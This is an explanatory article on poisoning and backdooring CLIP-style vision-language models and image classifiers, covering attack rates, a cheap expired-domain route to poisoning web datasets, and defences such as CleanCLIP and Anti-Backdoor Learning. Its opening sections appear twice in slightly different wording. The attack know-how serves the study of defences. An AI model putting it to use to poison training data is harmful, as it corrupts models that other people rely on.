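# Training vision-language models on poisoned image-text data: gradient ascent, caption rematching and staged training

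## How poisoned image-text pairs corrupt training

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. Many of these models learn from image-text pairs, which are images with their captions, that developers collect from the web by the million and use without human review. This lets an attacker carry out data poisoning, which means planting false examples in the training data so that the finished model makes one mistake of the attacker's choosing and otherwise works normally. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several training procedures meant to produce a sound model even while the poison stays in the data.

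### How CLIP learns

Most of this work attacks or defends CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its caption.

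CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Both vectors get rescaled to length one, so that their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Write $s_{ij}$ for this similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. For a batch of $N$ pairs the contrastive loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

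$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}
$$

For each image, the fraction in the first sum is the probability that the model gives to the image's own caption among all the captions in the batch. The second sum does the same for each caption among all the images, which makes the loss symmetric. Lowering the loss pulls the vectors of paired items together and pushes those of unpaired items apart.

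The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect probability. A caption that leads another by 0.3 in similarity is about 20 times as probable at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 73 times as probable at $\tau = 0.07$. Radford and colleagues started at 0.07 and let training adjust the value, but kept it from falling below 0.01. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so training pushed each image away from 32,767 wrong captions.

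After training, CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes without labelled examples of those classes. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. Poisoning can make the model pick the wrong class.

### A batch of three

Suppose a batch holds photographs of a cat, a bus and a beach with accurate captions, and $\tau = 0.1$. The similarities below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The last column is for a caption that an attacker uses later in the example.

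| Image | "a cat on a sofa" | "a bus in the street" | "a beach at sunset" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Beach | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Dividing the cat image's similarities to the three unpoisoned captions by $\tau$ gives 5, 2 and 1, and the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The cat caption's probability is 148.4/158.5, or 0.94, and its contribution to the loss is $-\log(148.4/158.5)$, about 0.07. The loss averaged over all six terms, three for images and three for captions, is 0.056, so further training on this batch would change the model little.

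The attacker then replaces the cat's caption with "a photo of a banana". After division, the cat row becomes 1, 2 and 1, so the banana caption, which the data labels as correct, gets a probability of only 0.21, while the bus caption gets 0.58. When the banana caption is matched against the three images, all three are equally similar to it, so the cat image gets a probability of one third. The batch loss rises to 0.47.

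Which way does training now move the cat? The derivative of the loss with respect to one similarity is

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij} + q_{ij} - 2\delta_{ij}}{2N\tau}
$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of caption $j$ given image $i$, $q_{ij}$ the probability of image $i$ given caption $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair and 0 otherwise. Training moves each similarity against its derivative. For the cat and its honest caption the value was −0.21, a gentle pull together. For the cat and the banana caption it is −2.4, a pull more than eleven times as strong. The cat and the bus caption get +1.0, a push apart. And since the cat caption has left the batch, nothing in it draws the image back towards "cat".

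The loss can also fall if the caption's vector moves and the image's vector doesn't, which wouldn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, addressed this by pairing the same image with many different captions that all name the target class. Moving the one image vector then lowers the loss more easily than moving all the captions' vectors.

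### Two attacks, and how to score them

A poisoned pair is one that an attacker planted, with a caption naming the class the attacker wants the model to predict. In targeted data poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image. The poisoned pairs all contain that image, which carries no special mark. Software that removes duplicates does little to stop the attack, because adding a little noise to each copy or changing a few words gets past an exact-match check. Carlini and Terzis found that these changes did not weaken the attack.

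A backdoor has a broader effect. It is a learned link between a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker adds to an image, and a target class, and it has no effect until the trigger appears. To create one, the attacker adds the trigger to many unrelated images and gives each a caption for the target class. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) tested three triggers that recur in later work: BadNet, a small visible patch; Blended, a faint second picture mixed into the first; and WaNet, a slight warping of the image. It also tested a label-consistent attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose accurate captions already name the target class. Because none of these captions is false, the attack is a problem for any defence that looks for mismatched pairs.

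Researchers describe a poisoning experiment with three numbers. The poisoning rate is $M/(M+N)$, where $M$ is the number of poisoned examples and $N$ is the number of clean ones. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. To measure it for a backdoor, Bansal and colleagues added the trigger to test images from other classes and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify a single image, so researchers repeat it over many images or many trained models and count the successes. A good attack does not lower clean accuracy, so an owner who tests only on ordinary images will not notice it.

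The academic models have low clean accuracy. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), about 3 million web images with captions, and reached about 19% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. OpenAI's CLIP with the same kind of image encoder, trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 59.6%. A defence that lowers accuracy by two percentage points therefore removes about a tenth of a CC3M model's accuracy.

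The usual threat model gives the attacker a small share of the data and no control over the training. Carlini and Terzis reasoned that older attacks on supervised models (those trained on labelled images) would need a million altered images in a dataset of CLIP's size, which is unrealistic, so they considered attackers with 100 to 10,000 times fewer. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), which introduced the defence SafeCLIP, allows up to 0.05% of the data for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for backdoors, or 1,500 and 4,500 pairs on CC3M. Its attacker also knows the model's architecture and the training settings. The defender runs the training. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), the defender does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target class or which pairs are poisoned.

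### How few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis were the first to run these attacks on models that learn from images and text together. They trained CLIP models on CC3M and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC for 30 epochs (passes through the data). For each targeted attack, they chose a random image from outside the training set and a random ImageNet class, then planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. They found captions by searching the dataset for the class name, which also matches "basketball hoop" when the target is a basketball. Even with this crude method, three poisoned pairs among 3 million made the model misclassify the chosen image 40% of the time across 32 trained models.

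Backdoors needed more poisoned pairs, with 300 in 3 million giving an attack success rate of 50%. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels in the corner of a 224 by 224 image, about half a percent of its area. No attack in either set of experiments lowered clean accuracy by a statistically significant amount. In the backdoored model, the vectors of two random images had a similarity of about 0.1 without the patch and 0.78 with it, which suggests that the patch outweighed nearly everything else in the picture. Larger models were easier to backdoor, as the attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters but worked reliably on one with 30 million.

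Later groups reported higher attack success rates than Carlini and Terzis for the same type of patch. Bansal and colleagues reached 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M, and Huang and colleagues reached 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Bansal's group trained for 64 epochs in batches of 128, while Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024. These differences may explain part of the gap, though neither group isolated the cause.

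Yang and colleagues summarise the targeted result by saying that poisoning 0.0001% of the training data can be enough, a figure that much of the defence literature starts from. That is 3 pairs in 3 million, or 400 in the 400 million behind OpenAI's CLIP. "Enough" here refers to the 40% success rate above. They add that supervised models need about 1%, a share 10,000 times larger. Carlini and Terzis take their own 1% figure from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker has to leave every label correct. That is harder than writing false captions, so I would not attribute the whole gap to how CLIP learns.

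## How poisoned image-text pairs corrupt training

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. Many of these models learn from millions of image-text pairs, which are images with their captions, that developers collect from the web and use for training without human review. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by planting false examples in the training data so that the finished model makes one mistake of the attacker's choosing and otherwise works normally. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several ways to train a sound model on data that still contains the poison.

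### How CLIP learns

Most of this work attacks or defends CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching the captions in a batch to their images.

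CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. CLIP rescales both vectors to length one, so that their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Write $s_{ij}$ for this similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. For a batch of $N$ pairs the contrastive loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

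$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}
$$

In the first sum, the fraction is the probability the model gives each image's own caption among all the captions in the batch. In the second, it is the probability the model gives each caption's own image among all the images, which makes the loss symmetric. Lowering the loss pulls the vectors of paired images and captions together and pushes those of unpaired ones apart.

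The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the captions' probabilities. At $\tau = 0.1$, a caption with a similarity 0.3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable, and at $\tau = 0.07$ it is about 73 times as probable. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so the loss pushed every image away from 32,767 wrong captions.

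After training, CLIP can sort images into classes without labelled examples. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the class whose caption vector is closest to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification, and the effects of poisoning usually appear here.

### A batch of three

Suppose a batch holds photographs of a cat, a bus and a beach with correct captions, and $\tau = 0.1$. The similarities below are made up to keep the arithmetic short. The last column is for a caption that an attacker will use shortly.

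| Image | "a cat on a sofa" | "a bus in the street" | "a beach at sunset" | "a photo of a banana" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Beach | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Dividing the cat image's similarities to the three clean captions by $\tau$ gives 5, 2 and 1, and the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The cat caption's probability is 148.4/158.5, or 0.94, and its contribution to the loss is $-\log 0.94$, about 0.07. The average over all six terms, three for images and three for captions, is 0.056, so training on this batch would change the model little.

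Now the attacker swaps the cat's caption for "a photo of a banana". The cat row becomes 1, 2 and 1 after division, so the banana caption, which training treats as correct, gets a probability of only 0.21, while the bus caption gets 0.58. When the banana caption is matched against the images, all three are equally unlike a banana, so the cat image gets a probability of one third. The batch loss rises to 0.47.

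Which way does training now move the cat? The derivative of the loss with respect to one similarity is

$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ij} + q_{ij} - 2\delta_{ij}}{2N\tau}
$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of caption $j$ given image $i$, $q_{ij}$ the probability of image $i$ given caption $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair and 0 otherwise. Training moves each similarity against its derivative. For the cat and its honest caption the value was −0.21, a gentle pull together. For the cat and the banana caption it is −2.4, a pull more than eleven times as strong. The cat and the bus caption get +1.0, a push apart. And since the cat caption has left the batch, nothing in it draws the image back towards "cat".

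The loss can also fall if the caption's vector moves and the image's vector stays where it is, which does not help the attacker. To avoid this, Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired the same image with many different captions that all name the target class. Moving the one image vector then lowers the loss more easily than moving every caption vector.

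### Two attacks, and how to score them

A poisoned pair is an image and caption that an attacker planted, where the caption names the class the attacker wants the model to predict. In targeted data poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image. The poisoned pairs all contain that image, which carries no special mark. Software that removes duplicates does little to stop the attack, because the attacker can get past an exact-match check by adding a little noise to each copy of the image or changing a few words in the caption. Carlini and Terzis found that these changes did not weaken the attack.

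A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker adds to an image, and a target class. It has no effect until the trigger appears. To create one, the attacker adds the trigger to many unrelated images and gives each a caption for the target class. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, tested triggers that recur in later work: BadNet, a small visible patch; Blended, a faint second picture mixed into the first; and WaNet, a slight warping of the image. They also tested a label-consistent attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose correct captions already name the target. Because no caption is false, this attack is hard to detect for defences that look for mismatched pairs.

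With $M$ poisoned and $N$ clean examples, the poisoning rate is $M/(M+N)$. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. To measure it for a backdoor, Bansal and colleagues added the trigger to test images from other classes and counted how many the model assigned to the target class. A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one specific image, so researchers repeat it over many images or many trained models and count the successes. A good attack does not lower clean accuracy, so an owner who tests only on ordinary images will not notice it.

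The academic models have low clean accuracy. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about 3 million web images with captions, and reached about 19% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. OpenAI's CLIP with the same kind of image encoder, trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 59.6%. If a defence lowers accuracy by two percentage points, a CC3M model therefore loses about a tenth of its accuracy.

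The usual threat model gives the attacker a small share of the data and no control over the training. Carlini and Terzis reasoned that older attacks on supervised models (those trained on labelled images) would need an unrealistic million altered images in a dataset of CLIP's size, so they considered attackers with 100 to 10,000 times fewer. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), which introduced the defence SafeCLIP, allows the attacker up to 0.05% of the data for targeted poisoning and 0.15% for backdoors, or 1,500 and 4,500 pairs on CC3M. This attacker also knows the model's architecture and the training settings. The defender runs the training. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the defender does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target class or which pairs are poisoned.

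### How few pairs are enough

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study these attacks on models that learn from images and text together. They trained CLIP models on CC3M and on a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC for 30 epochs (passes through the data). For each targeted attack, they chose a random image from outside the training set and a random ImageNet class, then planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. One way they found captions was to search the dataset for the class name, a crude method that also picks up "basketball hoop" when the target is a basketball. Even so, across 32 trained models, three poisoned pairs among 3 million made the model misclassify the chosen image 40% of the time.

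Backdoor attacks needed more poisoned pairs. With a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner of a 224 by 224 image, about half a percent of its area, 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million gave an attack success rate of 50%. None of the attacked models lost a statistically significant amount of clean accuracy. In the backdoored model, the vectors for two random images had a similarity of about 0.1. When both images had the patch, the similarity was 0.78, so the patch outweighed nearly everything else in the picture. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters but worked every time on one with 30 million.

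Later groups got higher figures with a patch. Bansal and colleagues reached 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M, and Huang and colleagues reached 100% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Bansal's group trained for 64 epochs in batches of 128, while Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024. These differences may explain part of the gap, though neither group isolated the cause.

Yang and colleagues report that poisoning 0.0001% of the training data can be enough for a targeted attack to reach the 40% success rate above. That is one pair in a million, or 3 in a dataset of 3 million pairs and 400 in the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP. They add that attacks on supervised models need to poison a share roughly 10,000 times larger, or about 1%. Carlini and Terzis take their own 1% figure from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker has to leave every label correct.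 This is harder than writing false captions, so the way CLIP learns probably does not explain the whole gap.

There is a fair amount of evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. The step from 3 pairs to 400 also assumes that the share is what matters. When Carlini and Terzis held a backdoor at 300 pairs and grew the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million, the attack stayed about as strong; with 75 pairs, it weakened only once the dataset passed a million. Bansal and colleagues used 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets of 500,000 to 3 million examples, and attack success stayed near 99%. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks CLIP through the text, single-target success levelled off at 35 poisoned samples per image. Text-only models behave similarly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 90 poisoned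 examples raised attack success above 80% whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Attack success depends on more than the number of poisoned pairs. On YFCC, Carlini and Terzis planted 15 pairs in 15 million, five times as many as on CC3M, and success fell to 20%. The training recipe also matters. In the language-model experiments, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. So 400 in 400 million is best read as a rough scale. A study of whether anyone could get poisoned data into a training set includes a measurement close to that scale.

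### Getting poison into a web dataset

Most large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the images later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noticed that some of the domains on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve any image from the old addresses. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, an open dataset of about 400 million pairs, would cost $60. COYO-700M had the same weakness on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

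This attacker is weaker than the one in the 2021 experiments because the captions are fixed in the list. However, the attacker can pick addresses whose captions already name the target class and replace only the images. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a local copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they chose 1,000 suitable image-caption pairs hosted on cheap domains, or 0.00025% of the data, and replaced all the images with the same unrelated one. After 32 epochs of training, a CLIP model assigned the chosen image to the target class in 60% of cases. A second version of the attack targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and made it flag 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

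A dataset can guard against this attack by listing a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that a downloader can reject any file that doesn't match. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack only works where this check is missing. The reply was that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it because websites routinely resize and re-encode their images, and that enforcing hashes on CC3M would shrink it to a third of its size.

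Nobody has caught an attacker poisoning a dataset of image-text pairs. Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains whose owner and images had both changed, and the closest they found to an attack was a domain squatter serving advertisements. Huang and colleagues found a backdoor that apparently arose by accident. CC3M contains 798 near-identical images of a birthday cake with the same caption. They reconstructed a trigger pattern from a public model trained on a larger dataset related to CC3M, and adding the pattern to ImageNet test images made the model assign 98.92% of them to that caption's class.

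### Where a defender can step in

A defender can filter the data before training, change the training, or repair the model afterwards. Filtering has to be very thorough. If an attacker plants 300 pairs for one image and a filter removes 99% of them, three remain, and three were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time on CC3M.

CleanCLIP is the standard example of repairing a poisoned model. Bansal and colleagues trained the model further on 100,000 clean pairs, adding to the CLIP loss a unimodal contrastive loss, which pulls each image towards an altered copy of itself and each caption towards a reworded one. Against the BadNet attack, this reduced attack success from 99.94% to 10.46%, while clean accuracy fell from 19.06% to 18.10%. The method depends on those clean pairs. When they trained on the poisoned data with the same two losses from the start, attack success was still 90.72%.

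Defenses that change the training process don't, in principle, need a separate clean dataset. ABL (2021) uses gradient ascent on samples that the model learned too quickly, RoCLIP (2023) pairs images with other captions, and SafeCLIP (2023) trains in stages based on estimated risk. All three must act early. Yang and colleagues found that, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, one epoch of ordinary CLIP training made poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones.

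## 2021, gradient ascent on samples learned too quickly

The oldest of these defences was developed for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list and use no captions. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) asked in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* whether a developer could train a clean model on a poisoned dataset without knowing how much of the data is poisoned or which samples are. Their method, ABL, lets the network learn the backdoor, picks out a few poisoned samples by how quickly the network learns them, and then trains on those samples in reverse, by gradient ascent.

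### What gives a backdoor away

A classifier's loss on one sample is usually the cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p is the probability that the network gives to the sample's label. Li and colleagues planted nine kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For each attack, they poisoned 10% of the images and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in all nine runs, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks were SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern, and FC and LBA, which target the network's internal features.

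They argue that an attacker can't easily keep the network from learning poisoned samples quickly. To fit a clean photograph of a cat, the network has to learn what cats look like in many poses, but to fit a poisoned image it only has to link the trigger to a label. A trigger that is harder to learn would give a weaker backdoor or need more poisoned samples. That seems right, but whether the network learns poisoned images faster than the clean ones in the same dataset depends on the dataset and the network as well as the trigger.

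They also observe that all the poisoned samples have the same label, the target class. In CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, the network learns one association from 5,000 poisoned images, so weakening it on some of them should weaken it on the rest.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for not simply deleting the low-loss samples after a few epochs and continuing to train. First, the loss curves are averages, so some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point, and the stronger attacks work with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. Second, if the developer waits longer, beyond epoch 20 or so, many clean images have a low loss too.

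### The algorithm

ABL first widens the gap between the two groups. For the first 20 epochs it replaces the ordinary loss with a local gradient ascent (LGA) loss, averaged over the whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell(x,y)-\gamma)\cdot \ell(x,y)\big]
$$

While a sample's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training raises it. Li and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the sample's label. The loss on clean samples stays near $\gamma$, while the loss on poisoned samples falls well below it.

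At the end of epoch 20, ABL ranks all samples by loss and isolates the lowest 1%. Call this suspected set $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ and the remaining 99% $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$. The second loss, global gradient ascent (GGA), has no threshold:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}_b}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]
$$

Training now lowers the loss on the large set and raises it on the suspected one. The method defines this stage as running from epoch 20 to epoch 100. In the experiments, Li and colleagues instead spent the first 60 of those epochs on ordinary training with the full dataset, to recover clean accuracy, and used the GGA loss only for the last 20. They cut the learning rate for those last 20 epochs to 0.0001, a thousandth of its starting value on CIFAR-10.

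### Four samples, one step of each stage

Suppose there are only two classes. A sample's loss then depends on a single number, its margin $m$, which is the score of its own label minus the score of the other: $\ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose also that training can move each margin separately, with a step size of 4. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)$, so a sample that the network already fits well gets only a small push. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and invented starting losses, one LGA step does this:

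| Sample | Loss before | Direction | Change in margin | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard | 1.60 | down | +0.80 | 1.02 |
| Clean, medium | 0.70 | down | +0.50 | 0.48 |
| Clean, easy | 0.40 | up | −0.33 | 0.52 |
| Poisoned | 0.10 | up | −0.10 | 0.11 |

The medium and easy clean samples end up on either side of 0.5, and the hard one is still moving towards it. The poisoned sample barely moves, although the loss is pushing it upwards. This suggests that fast-learned samples aren't held near 0.5 because the network already fits them so well when the sign flips that the upward push is weak. ABL then isolates the sample with the lowest loss, which is the poisoned one.

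Suppose ordinary training has lowered all four losses and is followed by one GGA step. The formula averages over each set separately, so the single isolated sample has three times the weight of each clean one.

| Sample | Loss before | Direction | Change in margin | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard | 0.40 | down | +0.44 | 0.28 |
| Clean, medium | 0.20 | down | +0.24 | 0.16 |
| Clean, easy | 0.10 | down | +0.13 | 0.09 |
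| Poisoned | 0.05 | up | −0.20 | 0.06 |

One step barely raises the poisoned sample's loss, but the gradient grows with the loss, so later steps raise it more. The loss reaches 0.23 after five steps, 1.3 after seven and 7.9 after nine. In a real network the samples share the same weights, so raising the loss on one triggered image also raises it on others with the same trigger. It can also raise the loss on clean images.

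### Results on image classifiers

Li and colleagues tested ABL against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes) and four on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. They used a poisoning rate of 10% and kept $\gamma$, the isolation rate and the schedule the same in every test. The table gives averages over the attacks, and its last column shows the clean accuracy of a model trained on unpoisoned data.

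| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ABL | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ABL | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% | 89.12% |
| GTSRB | 99.38% | 7.27% | 96.80% | 95.25% | 97.87% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.63% | 6.00% | 85.53% | 86.87% | 89.93% |

Results for individual attacks varied considerably around the averages. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 3.04% for BadNet and to 0.1% or less for SIG, FC and LBA, so the model still learned the slower attacks quickly enough for the defence to catch them. Attack success remained at 16.23% for Blended, 18.46% for an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, and 29.81% for one that combines ordinary image features into a trigger. Li and colleagues suspect that Blended is difficult because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles patterns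 in clean images.

The abstract's claim that ABL matches training on purely clean data is overstated, since ABL's average on CIFAR-10 is more than four points lower. ABL beats the undefended models there, but data augmentation alone could account for the gain. ABL used augmentation (random crops, flips and the like) during the 60 middle epochs, while the undefended models trained without it.

Against BadNet, with $\gamma$ at 0.5 or more, every isolated image was poisoned on all three datasets. With ordinary training instead of LGA, only 26% of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random. Li and colleagues got similar protection when they replaced LGA with the "flooding" loss, a technique against overfitting that also pushes low losses back up. The extra computation adds about four minutes to a 40-minute training run on CIFAR-10.

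### How 1% can be enough

The more surprising claim is that isolating 1% of the data is enough even when half the training set is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, that means finding 500 poisoned images and leaving another 24,500 in the training set. In this setting, ABL cut attack success from 100% to 4.98% for BadNet, 16.11% for Trojan (a patch optimised to excite the network), 27.28% for Blended and 25.74% for the changing trigger. Clean accuracy fell by two to five points. The claim therefore holds well for BadNet but only partly for the other attacks. When 70% of the data was poisoned, attack success was still only 5.02% for BadNet, but it rose to 62.28% for Blended and 69.36% for the changing trigger.

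Removing those 500 images from the data would not prevent the backdoor. Li and colleagues tried this at a 10% poisoning rate. They discarded the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, but the attack success rate was 100% because the model learned the backdoor from the remaining poisoned 9%. Shuffling the labels of the isolated images left the rate at 99.98%, while gradient ascent on the same images reduced it to 3.04%. ABL uses the isolated images as examples of the trigger. All the poisoned images rely on the same association, so reversing it on a few hundred of them reverses it for the rest.

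But the remaining poison is still in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$, where the GGA loss has the opposite effect. The weighting partly explains why this doesn't outweigh the effect of the isolated images. Each expectation is an average over its own set, so with 1% isolated, one isolated image counts for as much as 99 others. At a 50% poisoning rate, about half of $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_c$ is poisoned, so the remaining poison has a total weight of about 0.5, against 1 for the isolated images. Its weight is about 0.09 at a 10% poisoning rate and about 0.7 at 70%, which fits the weaker results at 70%.

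The order of training also matters. The ascent comes last and uses a very low learning rate, so the network has little chance to relearn the backdoor before training stops. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reran ABL and describe its final stage as ascent on the isolated set alone, in which case nothing in that stage teaches the backdoor.

### When the wrong samples are isolated

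ABL always isolates 1% of the data, even when none of it is poisoned. The isolated images are then all clean, and gradient ascent makes the network worse at recognising them. Li and colleagues found that this lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. They also found that isolating more data removed more of the backdoor but reduced accuracy further, and they recommend isolating less than 5%.

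Later groups found much larger losses. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran ABL with a single setting ($\gamma = 0.8$) against five attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, arguing that a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune for it. Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABL under more favorable conditions. They used a 10% poisoning rate for most attacks and reported the best of six values of $\gamma$ for each attack.

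| Retest of ABL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ABL | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu: CIFAR-10, fixed $\gamma$ | 88.36% | 28.72% | 87.12% | 82.20% |
| Pu: Imagenette, fixed $\gamma$ | 84.28% | 60.49% | 94.14% | 47.46% |
| Pu: Tiny-ImageNet, fixed $\gamma$ | 98.80% | 55.67% | 38.79% | 38.04% |
| Zhao: CIFAR-10, best $\gamma$ | 99.49% | 5.54% | 89.64% | 82.82% |
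| Zhao: GTSRB, best $\gamma$ | 99.84% | 34.83% | 97.25% | 93.30% |
| Zhao: Tiny-ImageNet, best $\gamma$ | 99.86% | 16.95% | 57.02% | 47.17% |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with only 9,469 training images, and every defence that Pu and colleagues tried on it, including their own, lost a lot of accuracy. ABL did especially badly against SIG, with clean accuracy falling to 16.90% and attack success still at 83.38%. Pu and colleagues attribute such failures to timing. Datasets differ in size and difficulty, so networks learn the same backdoor at different speeds. If the network hasn't learned the backdoor when ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, those images are easy clean ones, and the gradient ascent then unlearns them.

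So when a model learns poisoned samples slowly, the backdoor survives ABL and performance on clean images suffers. In some of these tests, the attack succeeded more often with ABL than with no defence. WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.30% to 88.57%. Pu and colleagues also tested Adaptive-Patch, an attack designed to entangle the backdoor with the network's normal behaviour, and its success rate rose from 37.30% to 99.34%. In 2021, Li and colleagues had noted that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned samples above $\gamma$, but they knew of no way to do it without controlling the training, whereas Adaptive-Patch needs only poisoned data.

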